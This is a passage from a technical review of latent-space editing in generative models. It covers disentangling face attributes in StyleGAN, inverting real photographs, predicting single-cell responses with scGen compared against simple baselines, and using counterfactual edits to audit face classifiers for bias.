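A generator of this kind can reproduce a correlation of 0.42 between two attributes in the photographs only if the cosine between their directions in Z is also 0.42.

Real scores follow this linear model only approximately. By the earlier estimate, the age score has a correlation of about 0.71 with the age direction, and the same calculation gives about 0.88 for gender. If the parts of the scores that the directions don't capture were unrelated, the correlation between the two scores would be about 0.49 × 0.71 × 0.88, or 0.31, but it is actually 0.42. Those parts therefore seem to be correlated too. The generator might combine age and gender in a non-linear way, or the scoring network might treat some signs of age as signs of masculinity. We can't distinguish between these explanations using Shen and colleagues' figures, because one network produced all the scores.

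### Subtracting one direction from another

Even if age and gender are correlated, an editor can look for a direction that changes age and leaves gender alone. Let n₁ be the age direction and n₂ the gender direction, both of length 1, and subtract some multiple c of n₂:

v = n₁ − c n₂

Moving along v leaves the gender coordinate n₂·z unchanged if v·n₂ = 0. Since n₂·n₂ = 1, this means n₁·n₂ − c = 0, so c = n₁·n₂ and

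v = n₁ − (n₁·n₂)n₂

The subtracted term is the projection of n₁ onto n₂. For example, let n₁ = (1, 0) and n₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 0.6, so

v = (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

The new direction has no component along n₂, because 0.64 × 0.6 − 0.48 × 0.8 = 0. But its dot product with n₁ is 0.64, so an edit with the same multiplier α has 64% of its former effect on attribute 1. To restore the full effect, the editor must increase α by a factor of about 1.56. Because the vector v has length 0.8, the code then moves 1.25 times as far as before, which is closer to the distance at which edits start to fail.

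The projected direction keeps a share 1 − (n₁·n₂)² of the original effect. With PGGAN's cosines, ageing a face while holding gender fixed keeps 76% of the ageing effect. Shen and colleagues call this technique conditional manipulation. In one of their examples, making a face older also tended to make it male, and the projection largely removed this side effect.

They also added glasses while holding both age and gender fixed. Here the editor has to project onto the plane that contains both directions, because subtracting the two projections separately overcorrects. With PGGAN's cosines, the separate subtractions would give

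n_glasses − 0.38n_age − 0.52n_gender

The dot product of this vector with n_age is 0.38 − 0.38 − 0.52 × 0.49, or about −0.25, so adding glasses would make the face younger. Solving for both coefficients at once gives 0.16 for age and 0.44 for gender. The resulting vector is perpendicular to both directions and keeps 71% of the effect on glasses.

### When perpendicular directions still interfere

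Age and glasses are also entangled in StyleGAN. Projection separated them in Z but hardly changed the edits in W, where the two directions were already almost perpendicular. Making a face older in W still added glasses. Shen and colleagues explain that the age direction StyleGAN had learned itself included glasses.

Perpendicular directions are weaker evidence of independence in W than in Z. The covariance of two linear scores is n₁ᵀΣn₂, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the codes. In W, Σ is not the identity, so this covariance can be large even when n₁·n₂ is zero.

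The effect of an edit depends on something else again, the rate at which the glasses score s₂ changes along the path:

d s₂(w + αn₁)/dα = n₁ · ∇s₂(w + αn₁)

Here ∇s₂ is the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. The edit leaves the score unchanged only if the score's rate of change is zero along the whole path. The latent direction n₂ is a single vector that summarises the gradient over the whole space, so it can miss a coupling that appears only in some parts of the space.

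Editing one attribute can change another even when their latent directions are nearly orthogonal. Suppose a generator has two standard Gaussian coordinates, where x controls age and glasses appear whenever y is above 1 or x is above 2.5. About 16% of faces have y above 1, while fewer than 1% have x above 2.5. The difference between the mean latent codes of faces with and without glasses therefore points almost exactly along y, and its cosine with the age direction is only 0.06. Subtracting the age direction's projection onto this glasses direction barely changes the age direction, and raising x from 0 to 3 still adds glasses to every face that lacked them.

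A better test is to edit a set of images, score every attribute with classifiers before and after, and see which scores changed. The result depends on how well the classifiers work.

### When the classifier is wrong

Wu and colleagues found that classifiers trained on CelebA's labels could confuse an attribute with the kind of person who usually has it. Their lipstick classifier could miss strong lipstick on a man, and their grey-hair classifier could miss grey hair on a woman. If such a classifier is used to choose the examples used to find a direction, the "lipstick" group will contain too few men, and the resulting direction will also make faces more feminine. The bias also affects testing, because the classifier may miss lipstick that an edit added to a man, or detect lipstick when the edit only made his face more feminine.

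To reduce the problem, Wu and colleagues measured the change in the logit, the classifier's raw score before it is converted to a probability. If the classifier lowers every man's lipstick score by a fixed amount, that amount cancels when the same man's scores before and after the edit are subtracted. A large change in the logit can also look small as a probability. For example, a rise in the logit from 4 to 6 raises the probability only from 98.2% to 99.8%.

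The classifier's bias doesn't cancel if the edit also changes gender. If the edit makes a face more feminine, a classifier that associates lipstick with feminine faces will report more lipstick even if the lips look the same. Using a different classifier doesn't help much if both were trained on the same labels.

Wu and colleagues turned this kind of test into a measure called attribute dependency. They edit each image until the logit of the target attribute has changed by a chosen amount, then record how much the logits of the other attributes have changed. They divide each change by the logit's standard deviation across generated images to make the attributes comparable. They report both the average change and the largest one. As a control, they keep an image's style values fixed but redraw the random noise that supplies fine texture. This changes the logits slightly, which shows how much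 of a measured side effect is noise in the classifiers.

Alaluf, Patashnik and colleagues (2022) faced a different classifier problem with StyleGAN3 in *Third Time's the Charm?*. StyleGAN3, the successor to StyleGAN2, keeps textures such as hair from sticking to fixed positions in the frame while the face moves. It can also be trained on tilted or off-centre faces, but the available attribute classifiers had been trained only on aligned ones. To score a tilted face, Alaluf and colleagues first replaced the code for the generator's first layer with the average code, which roughly straightened the face. They then used the straightened face's score as the label for the original code.

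The resulting directions were still more entangled than those from a generator trained on aligned faces, most noticeably for smiles. Alaluf and colleagues blame both inaccurate scores and the limits of straight-line edits, but their comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Editing individual style channels

If the generator's structure causes the coupling, editing at a different stage may avoid it. An edit in S can change a single channel, so Wu and colleagues tested whether S, which they call StyleSpace, is less entangled than Z and W.

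They generated 500,000 faces with StyleGAN2 and scored them with 40 attribute classifiers. They kept the 31 attributes for which more than 5% of faces were positive and more than 5% negative. For each, they used the most extreme 2% of faces at either end, half for training and half for testing. They then trained models to predict the attributes from the codes and computed three measures, each with a maximum of 1:

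- Disentanglement is high if each coordinate matters for predicting only one attribute.
- Completeness is high if each attribute depends on only one coordinate.
- Informativeness is the accuracy with which the code predicts the attributes.

Disentanglement and completeness can differ. If ten channels each control smiles and nothing else, their disentanglement is perfect, but the completeness for smiles is low.

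Alaluf and colleagues repeated the test on two versions of StyleGAN3, one trained on aligned faces and the other on unaligned faces:

| Generator | Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| StyleGAN2 | W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| StyleGAN2 | S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| StyleGAN3, aligned | Z | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| StyleGAN3, aligned | W | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
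| StyleGAN3, aligned | S | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| StyleGAN3, unaligned | Z | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| StyleGAN3, unaligned | W | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| StyleGAN3, unaligned | S | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

S scored highest on every measure in all three generators. In StyleGAN2, W contains almost as much information about the attributes as S, so the main advantage of S is that it separates this information better among its coordinates. W was more entangled in StyleGAN3 than in StyleGAN2, which makes S relatively more useful in StyleGAN3.

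In a separate comparison of S with W+, Wu and colleagues used a different random code from W for each layer. These mixtures produced less natural faces, and only 25 attributes were common enough to use. S again scored higher than W+, with 0.63 against 0.54 for disentanglement and 0.81 against 0.64 for completeness.

These measures evaluate only the coordinate axes, not every possible direction. As in the impossibility argument, a rotation could change W's scores without changing any image, so W may contain directions that separate attributes better than its axes do. The axes of S are meaningful because of the generator's design, in which each coordinate rescales one particular channel.

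Edits in StyleGAN3 are consistent with the scores. When Alaluf and colleagues trained StyleCLIP's mapper to edit codes in W+, even a local edit such as "angry" typically changed the background too. StyleCLIP's global directions in S preserved the background and the person's identity much better. The mapper adapts the edit to each face, but this was not enough to prevent entanglement in W+.

### Matching channels to attributes

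S has thousands of channels, so an editor needs a way to find the right one. Wu and colleagues compare a few images that have the attribute with the whole population of generated images. For each example, they express every style value as a number of standard deviations from the population average. They then compute, for each channel u,

θ_u = |m_u| / d_u

where m_u is the mean of these numbers over the examples and d_u is their standard deviation. Suppose that a channel is on average 2 standard deviations above normal in pictures of grey-haired people. If the examples vary by 0.5 around that average, θ is 4. If they vary by 2, θ is only 1, because the channel differs from normal much less consistently.

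This method needs no negative examples, which is convenient for an attribute such as blond hair, since a fair set of negatives would have to include every other hair colour. But the positive examples can still reflect correlations in the data. Pictures of grey-haired people also tend to show wrinkles and glasses, so channels for those may rank highly too, and a person has to check what each candidate channel does.

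For each of 26 attributes, Wu and colleagues used 1,000 examples to rank the channels, then looked through the top 30. They found at least one single-channel control for 16 attributes, including smiling, lipstick, glasses and gender. For 14 of the 16, the highest-ranked channel controlled the attribute. However, one of the 16 is earrings, and they mark its channel as entangled with gender.

Wu and colleagues tried to find the channels that control smiles, sideburns and grey hair using sets of 10, 20 or 30 examples. To narrow the search, they computed which part of the image each channel affects. Of the 6,048 channels that act on feature maps, 1,871 consistently affected one region, most often clothes or hair. When they considered only channels active in the relevant region, 20 examples were enough to put a correct channel among the top five more than 92% of the time, whereas InterFaceGAN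 uses thousands of examples.

The single-channel edits also had fewer side effects. For gender, grey hair and lipstick, attribute dependency was lower than with GANSpace or InterFaceGAN at every edit strength tested, and identity changed less, as measured by a face-recognition network. InterFaceGAN's grey-hair edit added wrinkles, while the single channel changed only the hair. The generator can therefore separate these properties, and much of the entanglement in the older edits came from the choice of direction or space. But the comparison favours StyleSpace, because all three attributes have a suitable channel.

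With this method, Wu and colleagues found no single channel that cleanly controlled any of the other ten attributes. They noticed that these attributes were correlated with other visible properties, such as high cheekbones with smiling and big lips with skin colour. When they searched by region instead, they found channels for two of the ten, arched eyebrows and bushy eyebrows.

"Young" was another of the ten, although wrinkles, grey hair and glasses each had their own channel. To make someone look older, an editor has to choose several channels to combine. Wrinkles are arguably part of looking old, while glasses are only correlated with it. Measuring entanglement can't settle this choice, which depends on what the editor means by age.

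### Adding bangs to a man

Entanglement remains a problem in text-guided editing. In *Training-Free Disentangled Text-Guided Image Editing via Sparse Latent Constraints*, Shabrina, Putri and colleagues (2025) studied a method called Predict, Prevent, and Evaluate (PPE). PPE uses a language model to predict which attributes are likely to change along with the requested one, and penalizes those changes during training. It makes the edits in StyleGAN2's W+ latent space.

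Shabrina and colleagues used PPE to add bangs to photographs of men. This is a hard case because most people with bangs in the training photographs are women. Despite PPE's safeguards, the edit also added signs of makeup and changed facial features associated with gender.

They attribute the unwanted changes to PPE's penalty on the squared size of the edit, which favours many small changes across all 18 layers over a few large changes. Their abstract describes the remedy as an L1 penalty, which would favour edits with many zeros, but the method itself is stricter. It keeps the changes to the fifth to eighth layers, which mainly affect hairstyle and mid-sized facial features, and sets those to the other 14 layers to zero. It needs no retraining. Härkönen and colleagues had used a similar restriction to turn heads without changing gender.

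In the published examples, the restricted edit adds bangs with less makeup and preserves identity better. The numerical evidence is much weaker. Shabrina and colleagues report that changes in gender and makeup fell to nearly zero, but they measured changes to the layers they associate with those attributes, which the rule sets to zero by definition. They didn't re-score the edited images with classifiers or ask people to compare them.

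They also report that the average absolute change fell from 0.152 to 0.041 (27% of the original) and the length of the edit from 23.1 to 13.2 (57%). If the edit were spread evenly over all 18 layers, keeping only 4 would leave 22% of the average change and 47% of the length, so most of the reduction comes from deleting the other layers.

The channels Wu and colleagues found in StyleGAN2 give reason to doubt that the rule fully prevents changes to gender. Their lipstick channel takes its value from the twelfth layer's code, which the rule leaves unchanged. But their gender channel and one of their channels for bangs both take their values from the eighth layer's code, which can still change under the rule. Restricting an edit to certain layers can't separate two properties controlled within the same layer, whereas an edit in S could change the channel for bangs alone.

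## Can real photographs and measured data be edited this way?

To add bangs to a photograph of a real man, an editor first needs a latent code that reproduces the photograph. A VAE's encoder supplies one directly, while a GAN requires inversion. The reproduction is seldom exact, and the codes that reproduce a photograph most closely tend to give worse results when edited.

Edited photographs are also hard to check for correctness, because there is usually no real picture of the same moment with only the edited feature, such as a smile, changed. Edits to measurements of living cells can be checked against real measurements, at least for groups of cells.

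### Three ways to find a code

The first method, optimization, keeps the generator fixed and treats the code as the unknown. A program generates an image from a starting code, measures how far the image is from the photograph x, and adjusts the code to reduce the difference. Roich, Mokady and colleagues (2021), in *Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images*, used a version from the StyleGAN2 paper, which minimizes

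d(x, G(w, η)) + λL(η)

Here w is a code in W, η is StyleGAN2's layer noise, and d is a perceptual distance like the one used to measure path length. The penalty L(η) keeps important parts of the picture out of the noise, where editing w could not change them. The search takes about a minute per photograph in W. Roich and colleagues ran a longer search in W+, which took 4.5 minutes.

The second method trains an encoder on many images so that the fixed generator can reproduce each image from the code the encoder outputs. The trained encoder then encodes a new photograph in less than a second. A hybrid method starts from the encoder's code and improves it by optimization.

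Optimization usually matches a photograph more closely than an encoder does, but *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* (Tov et al., 2021) argues that an encoder's codes are easier to edit. An encoder's output changes smoothly with its input, so its codes stay in a compact region of the latent space, whereas optimizing separately for each photograph can produce a code almost anywhere in that space.

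### Faithful codes and editable codes

Tov and colleagues distinguish distortion, the difference between the photograph and its reconstruction, from perceptual quality, which is how realistic the reconstruction looks to someone who hasn't seen the photograph. They call a code editable if editing it produces the intended changes and keeps the image realistic.

A code in W+ can depart from StyleGAN's training in two ways. Its vectors can differ between layers, and each vector can lie outside the range that the mapping network produces. Tov and colleagues showed the effect by generating a car from an ordinary code in W and then inverting the picture into W+. The new code gave a nearly identical car, but edits that worked on the original code warped the car when applied to the new one. Inversion only makes the images match at the starting code, and does not test the generator's output at w +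 αn, which is the edited image.

Their encoder, e4e, stays close to W. It outputs one vector w and a set of offsets, so that the code for an 18-layer generator is

(w, w + Δ₁, …, w + Δ₁₇)

Training starts with every offset at zero and allows them to become nonzero one at a time, with a penalty on their lengths. A discriminator also learns to distinguish the encoder's vectors from real codes in W, while the encoder learns to produce vectors that the discriminator classifies as real.

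Tov and colleagues compared e4e with the same encoder trained without these constraints. To test how well each recovers a known code, they generated 5,000 faces from random codes in W and encoded them again. The recovered codes were 58 units from the originals on average with e4e and 365 units without the constraints. They also asked 87 people which of two images looked more realistic:

| Images | Perceptual distance from photo, unconstrained | Perceptual distance from photo, e4e | Preferred e4e before editing | Preferred e4e after editing |
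|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.17 | 0.23 | 56% | 86% |
| Cars | 0.32 | 0.32 | 74% | 82% |
| Horses | 0.36 | 0.45 | 94% | 87% |

The conflict is clearest for faces. The unconstrained encoder reproduced them more closely than e4e, and its reconstructions looked almost as realistic, but once Tov and colleagues edited the codes, its images looked clearly less realistic than e4e's. For cars, the constraints did not measurably increase distortion. The votes concern only realism, so they don't show whether an edit made the requested change or kept the person recognisable.

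Automatic measures of realism gave contradictory results for edited faces. The unconstrained encoder had the better Fréchet inception distance (62 against 81, where lower is better), while e4e had the better sliced Wasserstein distance (44 against 49). Both measures compare whole collections of images, so distortion also affects the scores. Tov and colleagues give the example of a method that adds a convincing beard to every man. Each picture would look real, but the collection would no longer match the original photographs.

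They also proposed a test that needs no human judges. It encodes a photograph, edits the code, generates an image, encodes that image and reverses the edit. The result should equal the first code. If E is the encoder and w = E(x), the error for a straight edit is

‖w − [E(G(w + αn)) − αn]‖ = ‖(w + αn) − E(G(w + αn))‖

The right-hand side is the encoder's error in recovering the code of the edited image. The photograph affects this error only through w, so an encoder could pass this test and still reproduce the photograph badly.

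### Adjusting the generator to fit the photograph

Roich and colleagues approached the problem from the other side. Their method, pivotal tuning, accepts an imperfect code and changes the generator until that code produces the photograph. It has two steps:

1. Find a code w_p in W by optimization. This code is called the pivot.
2. Keep w_p fixed and adjust the generator's weights θ to minimize d(x, G(w_p; θ)) + ‖x − G(w_p; θ)‖².

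If θ* are the new weights, the edited photograph is G(w_p + αn; θ*). The direction n still comes from the original generator, so the method works only if tuning leaves n's effect mostly unchanged.

Changing the weights can also damage images far from the pivot, especially when one generator has to reproduce several people. To limit this, Roich and colleagues draw a random code w_z at each training step and move 30 units towards it from the pivot:

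w_r = w_p + 30(w_z − w_p)/‖w_z − w_p‖

A loss term then penalizes any difference between the images that the old and new weights produce from w_r. In a generator tuned for 12 people, this kept images from random codes almost unchanged. The whole procedure takes less than three minutes per photograph.

Roich and colleagues tested the methods on 1,000 photographs of celebrities. They measured identity with a face-recognition network, and they measured how far the same pose edit turned each head:

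| Method | Perceptual distance | Identity, unedited | Turn from the same edit | Identity, 5° turn | Identity, 10° turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization in W | 0.40 | 0.80 | 15° | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Optimization in W+ | 0.34 | 0.85 | 11.15° | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| e4e | 0.40 | 0.75 | 14.6° | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Pivotal tuning | 0.09 | 0.90 | 14.86° | 0.84 | 0.78 |

Pivotal tuning reproduced the photographs far better than the other methods, and the pose edit had almost as strong an effect on its images as on codes in W. The same edit turned heads about a quarter less in W+. This makes W+ look better at preserving identity than it is, because a weaker edit leaves more of the face unchanged.

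The last two columns correct for this by comparing edits that turn the head by the same angle. Pivotal tuning still scored highest, but its lead over W+ was only 0.02 at 5 degrees and 0.01 at 10. W+ also kept identity better than W or e4e. For head turns, a larger edit strength may therefore make up for much of the weak response in W+, although identity scores don't always reflect warping and other visible flaws. Small differences between columns mean little, because e4e's identity score is higher after a 5-degree turn than before any edit.

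Pivotal tuning weakens the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and editability but doesn't remove it, and the choice of pivot still matters. Starting from the average code or a random one left much more distortion, and a pivot in W+ weakened the smile and pose edits. *Cycle Encoding of a StyleGAN Encoder for Improved Reconstruction and Editability* (2022) reports that even within the recommended procedure, running the first optimization for longer made the final reconstruction more accurate but less editable, perhaps because the code became too specialized for one picture.

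### Faces that turn in three dimensions

A 3D-aware generator can show the same face from different camera positions, even though each training photograph shows a person from only one. Editing is harder with these generators because a change, such as adding glasses, has to look right from every angle. Vinod (2025), in *Efficient Few-shot Identity Preserving Attribute Editing for 3D-aware Deep Generative Models*, adds that their latent spaces depend on the camera pose and are highly entangled.

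Vinod used GMPI, a generator that adds a transparency network to StyleGAN2. It outputs a stack of partly transparent images at different depths, which a renderer combines into a view from any chosen camera position. The latent codes still pass through W and W+, so an editor can add a latent direction as usual.

To find a direction for glasses, Vinod cut glasses out of up to ten photographs and pasted them onto one face. An encoder converted the face with and without each pair of glasses into codes. A singular value decomposition then combined the differences between the codes into one direction. The pasted pictures look crude, but the encoder and generator turn them into realistic faces. Ageing can't be pasted on, so Vinod used an existing ageing network to make an older version of the face.

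Like White's blurred copies, these pairs avoid many accidental correlations. But the direction describes a change to one face and may not suit others.

Vinod used pivotal tuning for photographs unlike the training data. In three dimensions, a single photograph can correct the generator's output only for the view it shows, so a front view gives no direct check on how the person looks from the side.

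### Predicting how cells respond to treatment

Single-cell RNA sequencing measures the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells. Lotfollahi and colleagues introduced scGen in 2019 to predict how this activity changes when cells receive a drug or meet an infection. It trains a VAE on treated and untreated cells and uses the difference between their mean codes, δ (treated minus untreated), as a latent direction with an edit strength of 1. *Adaptive resampling for improved machine learning in imbalanced single-cell datasets* gives the step as

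z_p = z_c + δ

Here z_c is the code of an untreated cell and z_p is the predicted code of the same cell after treatment. The decoder turns z_p into predicted gene activity.

Researchers can test the prediction by keeping the treated cells of one type, such as B cells, out of training. They compute δ from the other types, add it to the codes of untreated B cells, and compare the decoded result with the real treated B cells. The test compares groups of cells because sequencing destroys a cell, so nobody can measure the same cell before and after treatment.

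Sun, Zheng and colleagues ran this test on scGen in *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* (2026). One of their data sets has 16,893 human immune cells of seven types, some treated with interferon-β, a protein involved in the response to viruses. They held out each type in turn and compared the predicted and actual average activity of the 100 genes that responded most. scGen's R² was 0.868, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

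### How much does the latent space add?

For comparison, a simple baseline with no neural network had an R² of 0.810. It adds the average change in gene activity in the other cell types directly to the average for the untreated cells of the held-out type.

The baseline is closely related to scGen. Suppose that the encoder and decoder were both linear and reproduced every cell exactly. Decoding z_c + δ would then give

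x_c + Δ

where x_c is the untreated cell's gene activity and Δ is the average change in the other types. Every cell would shift by the same amount, exactly as in the baseline. scGen can do better only because its networks are non-linear, so the same δ can change different cells by different amounts. On these data, that flexibility raised R² by 0.058.

Sun and colleagues found that most of this gain came from the size of the response. Monocytes and dendritic cells react strongly to interferon, so the average change was too small for them and too large for cell types that react weakly. They therefore multiplied Δ by a separate number for each cell type. When they chose the best number using the true response, R² was 0.877. When they estimated it from the activity of interferon-related genes in untreated cells, R² was 0.872, slightly above scGen's.

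The shared direction was mostly right, but each cell type needed its own edit strength. Checking that an edited face looks plausible can't detect this kind of error, because a smile that is too weak for a particular person still looks like a smile. Measuring the error requires a photograph of the person's real smile.

The complete method of Sun and colleagues also gives more weight to cell types that resemble the held-out one. It then adjusts how much each gene varies between cells:

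x′ = m + (x − c)√(v/v_c)

For each gene, x is the activity in an untreated cell, c and v_c are the average and variance over untreated cells, and m and v are their predicted values after treatment. The table gives the R² for the 100 most responsive genes in all four data sets:

| Cells and treatment | Held out | scGen | Method without a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human immune cells, interferon-β | Cell type | 0.868 | 0.924 |
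| Mouse gut cells, *Salmonella* | Cell type | 0.742 | 0.887 |
| Mouse gut cells, parasitic worm | Cell type | 0.846 | 0.888 |
| Immune cells of four mammals, bacterial toxin | Species | 0.409 | 0.576 |

The simpler method performed better on every data set, and neither method predicted the response of a new species well. Newer neural networks were not reliably better. scPRAM, for example, beat scGen on all nine of the study's measures for the interferon and cross-species data, but on none for the worm infection.

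Measured cells also make it possible to check whether a method predicts the variation within a group. On the interferon data, scGen's predictions of each gene's variance had an R² of 0.60, compared with 0.65 for assuming that treatment left the variances unchanged. scGen therefore improved the prediction of the average cell but made the prediction of the spread less accurate. A similar failure in face editing could easily be missed if only a few well-chosen examples were shown.

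These comparisons come from researchers presenting their own method, which they designed after studying scGen's errors on the interferon data. The other three data sets are therefore a fairer test. scGen did better in some cases, such as predicting average activity over all genes in rat cells (0.901 against 0.887). The simpler method assumes that treatment strengthens or weakens existing activity, and Sun and colleagues expect it to fail if cells change into a different type.

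### What the other benchmarks tested

Several benchmarks have found that neural networks predict cell responses no better than simple methods do, but many of these benchmarks didn't include scGen. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven other models on a different problem, predicting what happens when researchers switch particular genes on or off rather than how a new cell type responds to a known treatment.

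One of their baselines was vector arithmetic on the measurements themselves. If y₀ is the average gene activity of unaltered cells, and y_A and y_B are the averages after changing gene A or gene B alone, the prediction for changing both is

y_A + y_B − y₀

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues trained the models on 100 single changes and 62 pairs, then tested them on another 62 pairs. Every model had a substantially larger error than this sum, even though the sum used no data from pairs. These models included CPA, which, like scGen, represents the effect of a treatment in a latent space. For genes whose changes were absent from training, none of the models tested consistently predicted better than the average response to the training changes. *Systema* (2025) also found that simple averages did about as well as CPA and two other models across ten data sets. Neither study tested scGen.

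*A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) tested scGen and 12 other models. Ten of its 25 data sets tested predictions for new cell types or species, including the interferon, worm and cross-species experiments that Sun and colleagues used. No model was consistently accurate, and accuracy was lower when the new cells were less similar to the training cells.

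The choice of measure can change the apparent result. Li and colleagues found that predicted and actual gene activity after single-gene changes correlated above 0.95 in most data sets, and the scores were highest when the change had little effect. In such cases, even a prediction of no change would score well, much as a weak edit to a face preserves the person's identity. When they compared only the differences from untreated cells, larger effects gave better scores. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* notes that large pretrained models beat the simple baselines on some measures in several recent benchmarks, and it describes the question as unsettled.

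## Can latent edits show what a classifier relies on?

An auditor can use latent edits to test what a separate image classifier relies on. To test a smile detector, for example, the auditor generates a face, adds makeup with a latent direction, and runs the detector on both versions. If the makeup changes the detector's output, the detector may be relying on something unrelated to smiling. The edited version is a counterfactual image, meant to differ from the original in only one property.

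Error rates on real photographs can't establish which features a classifier relies on. In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019), Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues trained a smile classifier on CelebA, and it classified 89.3% of faces correctly. It labelled 19.0% of unsmiling faces with heavy makeup as smiling, but only 12.3% of those without. However, people who wear heavy makeup may also differ in gender, age and hair, and any of these could explain the gap.

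### Testing a smile classifier

Denton and colleagues therefore edited faces and measured what they call score sensitivity:

S = E[ f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z)) ]

Here f is the classifier's score, from 0 for no smile to 1 for a smile. The vector d is a latent direction multiplied by the edit strength, and E is the average over random latent codes z. If adding makeup raises the average smile score from 0.50 to 0.56, S is 0.06. The researchers also counted how often the edit moved the score across 0.5, with separate counts for labels that changed from "no smile" to "smile" and from "smile" to "no smile".

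A large S shows that the edit has a consistent effect, but an S near zero doesn't show that the edit has no effect on individual scores. If makeup raises one face's score by 0.15 and lowers another's by 0.15, the average is zero.

Denton and colleagues used a GAN with codes of 128 numbers and a separately trained encoder that converted photographs into codes. For each attribute, they took 800 codes of faces with it and 800 of faces without it. As in InterFaceGAN, the latent direction was the normal to a linear classifier's boundary, scaled to length 1. They balanced the two groups on CelebA's "smiling" and "male" labels to keep both properties out of the other directions.

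The edit strength ranged only from −1 to 1, while a typical code of 128 numbers has a length of about 11.3. The results are therefore unlikely to come from edited codes being unlike those in training.

The smile score changed roughly in proportion to the edit strength, and some attributes affected it more than others. The effects were larger for faces that started with a score between 0.3 and 0.7. In the published examples, edits to attributes such as age, makeup and stubble flipped the classifier's label even though the mouth looked nearly the same.

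### Two explanations for one result

Denton and colleagues point out that such a result could mean the classifier responds to the edited property or to something else that the edit changed. Their makeup edits often changed the hair as well, and sometimes added or removed a beard.

When an edit changes two attributes at once, the score alone can't show which one the classifier relies on. Suppose an edit adds one unit of makeup and half a unit of hair length, and the smile score rises by 0.10. The rise would be the same whether the classifier added 0.10 per unit of makeup and ignored hair length, or added 0.20 per unit of hair length and ignored makeup.

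Denton and colleagues consider the test valid only if both images look realistic, people see the difference between them as a change in the chosen property, and the edit doesn't change how people perceive the smile. They checked the last condition by inspecting the images themselves and left a larger study with human raters to future work. An obvious change to the mouth is therefore unlikely, but a faint one could still flip the classifier's label for a face whose score started near 0.5.

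### Having people rate every face

In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020), Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues used human raters. They were responding to a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial gender classifiers on photographs of members of parliament from Africa and Scandinavia. The classifiers had much higher error rates for dark-skinned women than for other groups. Balakrishnan and colleagues asked whether skin colour itself caused the errors.

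They first had people rate 5,000 faces generated by StyleGAN2, then computed latent directions from the ratings. Labels from a classifier would have passed its biases into the directions. They then made each direction parallel to the boundaries for the other attributes, much as InterFaceGAN does by projection. From each of 1,000 starting points, they generated eight faces, one for every combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance.

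Five people rated each of the 8,000 faces on each of eight scales, including age, makeup, facial hair and how fake the image looked. Together with the ratings of the first 5,000 faces, this made 520,000 ratings, which cost about $6,200 at 1.2 cents each. The ratings replaced the intended values, so if an edit was meant to produce a woman but people saw a man, the face counted as a man. Balakrishnan and colleagues removed faces that looked fake, ambiguous or too young, which left 5,335.

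They tested two gender classifiers of their own, which made the same pattern of errors on the parliamentary photographs as the commercial systems. To separate the attributes, they used a regression. In its simplest form it is

e = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + noise

where e is the classifier's error on a face and each x is a rated attribute. In the makeup example, hair length will change more in some edited faces than in others, and this variation lets the regression estimate the effects of makeup and hair separately. (Because the errors lie between 0 and 1, the actual analysis used logistic regression.)

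Facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age all had significant effects on the error, while skin colour had a negligible effect. Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest that hair length explains the discrepancy with the parliamentary photographs. The classifiers made more errors on short-haired women, and very few light-skinned women in those photographs have short hair, so the errors there appear to be linked to dark skin. If hair length is the cause, the remedy would be to train on more images of short-haired women and long-haired men of all races.

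Balakrishnan and colleagues did not test the commercial systems on the generated faces, so this result doesn't rule out bias in those systems. StyleGAN2 also tends to generate white-looking faces, and changing a generated face's skin tone may not reproduce other differences between real groups. Whatever the cause, dark-skinned women in the real photographs were still misclassified more often.

A coefficient β measures a causal effect only under three conditions:

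- The equation must fit the data reasonably well. Age and gender, for example, affected the errors jointly, and not just by adding up.
- The regression must include every relevant attribute. Lengthening a man's hair sometimes added a beard, which the raters had recorded and the regression could take into account. Turning a dark-skinned man into a woman tended to add earrings, which nobody had rated.
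- The regression must leave out attributes that the edited attribute itself affects. If ageing turns hair grey and the regression includes grey hair, the coefficient for age will miss the part of its effect that comes through the hair.

### Drawing a causal graph

The grey hair example shows that "change only one property" can be ambiguous. An auditor might want to know how a classifier would treat the same person at 70, including any grey hair, or how it responds to wrinkles alone. Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, make the choice explicit with a causal graph. An arrow from "young" to "grey hair" means that changing age should also change the hair, but not the reverse.

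Their method, ImageCFGen, uses a generator that takes the attributes as a separate input, so it needs no latent direction. It follows three steps from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation:

1. **Abduction.** An encoder takes an image x and its attributes a, and computes a latent code z = E(x, a) for everything else in the picture.
2. **Action.** The auditor sets the chosen attribute to a new value.
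3. **Prediction.** The program updates the attributes that depend on it in the graph, which gives a new list a_c. The counterfactual image is then G(z, a_c).

Dash and colleagues prove that the result is a valid counterfactual if the causal graph is correct, the data determine the equations behind its arrows, and the encoder, generator and equations have been learned perfectly. No real system meets the last condition. They could measure the errors for handwritten digits because a program can compute stroke thickness, but no such formula exists for a face.

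They tested a classifier trained on CelebA's label "attractive", using 10,000 photographs. They compared each counterfactual with the generator's reconstruction of the photograph and not with the photograph itself, so that errors in reconstruction would affect both images. If y_r is the label of the reconstruction and y_c that of the counterfactual, their measure of bias is

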